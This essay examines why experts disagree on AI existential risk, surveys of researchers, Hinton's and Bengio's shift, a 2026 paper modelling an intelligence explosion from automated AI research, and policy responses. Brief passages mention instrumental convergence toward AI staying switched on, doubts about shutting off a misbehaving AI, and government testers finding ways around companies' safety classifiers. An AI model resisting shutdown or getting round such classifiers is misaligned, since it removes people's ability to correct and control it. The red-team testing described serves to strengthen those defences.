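People may also disagree because some of them have never come across the main ideas. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about 10 percent of those he contacted. Two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

Only 21 percent of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) were less likely than the others to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (15 percent versus 41 percent).

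Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. His results support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent (0.23 squared) of the variation in that belief. Part of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the terms and were already worried. People who become worried for other reasons also tend to read more about the subject.

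Field then tested the idea more directly by giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. No text clearly changed people's views. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result makes it unlikely that a few pages would convince many sceptics.

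The participants were less divided than their public arguments suggest. Although 43 percent thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77 percent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. An expert can think the warnings go too far and still support more work on safety.

### Whether engagement brings people into safety work

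In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting the main arguments for existential risk and asking for objections. Gates followed up several months later. About half of those who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

That is a good result for a single conversation, if the answers are accurate. But "something new" could mean reading a paper or changing careers, and the researchers were reporting their own actions to the person who had interviewed them. There was also no comparison group, so some might have done the same without the interview, especially in a year when AI improved quickly.

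Gates also found that AI researchers preferred technical material written by other AI researchers to philosophical essays. Field's participants gave their highest rating to an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Safety researchers who want recruits may therefore have to publish results that engineers can examine, including some that could help them build AI.

Concern about AI does not automatically bring people into safety research. Many respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey seem to have wanted more of this research without wanting to do it themselves. Seventy percent wanted society to give it a higher priority, and 54 percent considered alignment at least a very important problem. Most also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on those other problems.

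The best-known converts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. Recent language models had impressed him, and he had concluded that digital systems have an important advantage over brains because copies of a model can share what each one learns.

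Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. Students and colleagues had raised existential risk with him for years, but it worried him much more after the release of ChatGPT. He redirected his research towards safety, led the first International AI Safety Report and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI systems without goals of their own.

Better AI systems seem to have changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds more than the safety community did, though its arguments may have helped them interpret what they saw. Bengio's case is better evidence of recruitment because he changed what he works on, while Hinton has mostly used his reputation to warn the public. Hinton's fame draws attention to his risk estimates but doesn't make them more accurate. In September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence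 Could Kill Humans*, he said that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, and that nobody knew how to estimate it.

### A joint warning about automated AI research

The same month, Hinton and Bengio joined 20 other authors in warning about AI that does AI research. The others included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation could compress years of progress into months. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists it as a working paper from two policy institutes.

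They start with the number of researchers that AI could replace. OpenAI's computers can generate around $10^{13}$ tokens, or short pieces of text, each day. In one test, models used about $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If a future model matched a top researcher and cost no more to run, OpenAI could operate the equivalent of

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^5} = 2 \times 10^7$$

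researchers, or 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

A larger workforce speeds up progress once, but an intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating. Better AI systems do more research, which produces still better systems, but good ideas also become harder to find. The paper uses a standard model from economics to compare these effects. If $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of research labour, then

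$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how much additional labour helps, and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, the amount of labour rises in proportion to the quality of the software. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so progress accelerates if $r = \lambda/\beta$, which they call the returns to research effort, is above 1. Progress continues at a steady rate if $r$ is exactly 1 and slows down if it is lower.

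Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ from past progress in three areas of AI research, and their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Their estimates averaged 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

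The conclusion changes completely if $r$ is below 1. With $\beta$ still at 1.01 and $r$ at 0.8, each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last. Nine doublings would take more than six years, and progress would slow to less than a third of its original speed. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent credible interval for $r$ extends below 0.8.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the estimates could be wrong. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting paper authors, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields who also contributed. Computing power was growing quickly in the same period, so some gains credited to better software may really have come from more chips, which would make the true $r$ lower. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these could make $r$ higher.

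The calculation also leaves out other obstacles. If experiments need more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the calculation would take about two weeks. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model. Nobody knows how far that would work, or how much some hard-to-automate tasks would slow everything else.

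Much of the missing evidence is inside AI companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report it. Much of what the companies would report is among the 14 measures Chan had proposed with other colleagues in March. A breakdown of research spending between people, experiments and AI labour would also give a better estimate of $r$. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government with powers to slow AI research could abuse them by slowing every company except one it favoured.

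Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, but its estimates of $r$ come from published research, not their employers' records. Their participation therefore adds little to the evidence, though it makes the proposal harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders who don't understand the technology.

### What other AI researchers think about automation

AI researchers were familiar with the idea of an intelligence explosion long before this warning. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked them about the argument that progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years once AI did nearly all research and development. Each time, the median answer was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

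In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's Romanian-language report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26 percent thought AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help, and another 21 percent expected this within two years. Sixty-four percent considered it at least somewhat plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly 40 percent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down.

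The survey was small, and its participants probably didn't all mean the same thing by self-improvement. Someone who thinks it already exists may mean only that AI writes much of the code for new models, which is far less than an AI system designing its successor without human help. The answers suggest that many researchers share the concern in the Chan paper, but they are poor evidence about when an intelligence explosion might begin.

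### Whether governments listen

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Within weeks, Britain announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit that November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Bengio was chosen to lead an international scientific report. ChatGPT's popularity had already made AI a political issue, but the support of famous scientists made it easier for ministers to talk about extinction without seeming foolish.

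That attention did not last. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who feared extinction seemed to be losing the argument. Interest returned after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Scripps News reports that politicians reacted with alarm. His warning followed a recent accident, so it is difficult to separate the effect of his expertise from that of the accident.

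Experts also give governments such different advice that a minister could find one to support almost any policy. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35 percent thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought the evidence was very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

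Experts have had clearer results when they tested particular safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found several ways around the classifiers, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen them. The testers and the companies did not have to agree about the probability of extinction for this work to be useful.

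So far, the September warning has not led to the reporting rules it recommends, and the voluntary White House accord does not impose them. Expert credibility has helped put existential risk on the political agenda but has had much less effect on what companies must do.

### Experts who warn and keep building

The paper Pachocki signed calls for audits and mandatory reports, which would cost his employer, OpenAI, money and could reveal its plans. Some people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, and readers have a reason to be suspicious of Pachocki because he is warning about a process that OpenAI is trying to bring about. But a company that only wanted publicity could have found a less expensive way to get it than calling for audits and mandatory reports.

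Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, advised people to be suspicious because the company pays her. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that too many came from safety teams, so their estimates do not represent company staff in general.

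A more serious objection is that experts can understand the danger and build the systems anyway. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found in 2023 that experts from AI companies supported a list of 50 safety practices even more strongly than experts from universities and civil society did. One of the practices was to pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic later weakened its promise to pause. Some founders of AI companies had also entered the field because of warnings about AI.

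Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to International Business Times, he said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were racing to get there first. If he is right, more discussion of existential risk could still change minds at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where staff need a reason to believe that rivals will slow down too.

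Irving thinks companies overstate this difficulty and could stop on their own. Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Whether he is right depends on how much less safe the company's models would be without him, and on whether his presence makes it easier for the company to keep building them. Outsiders have almost no way to judge either.
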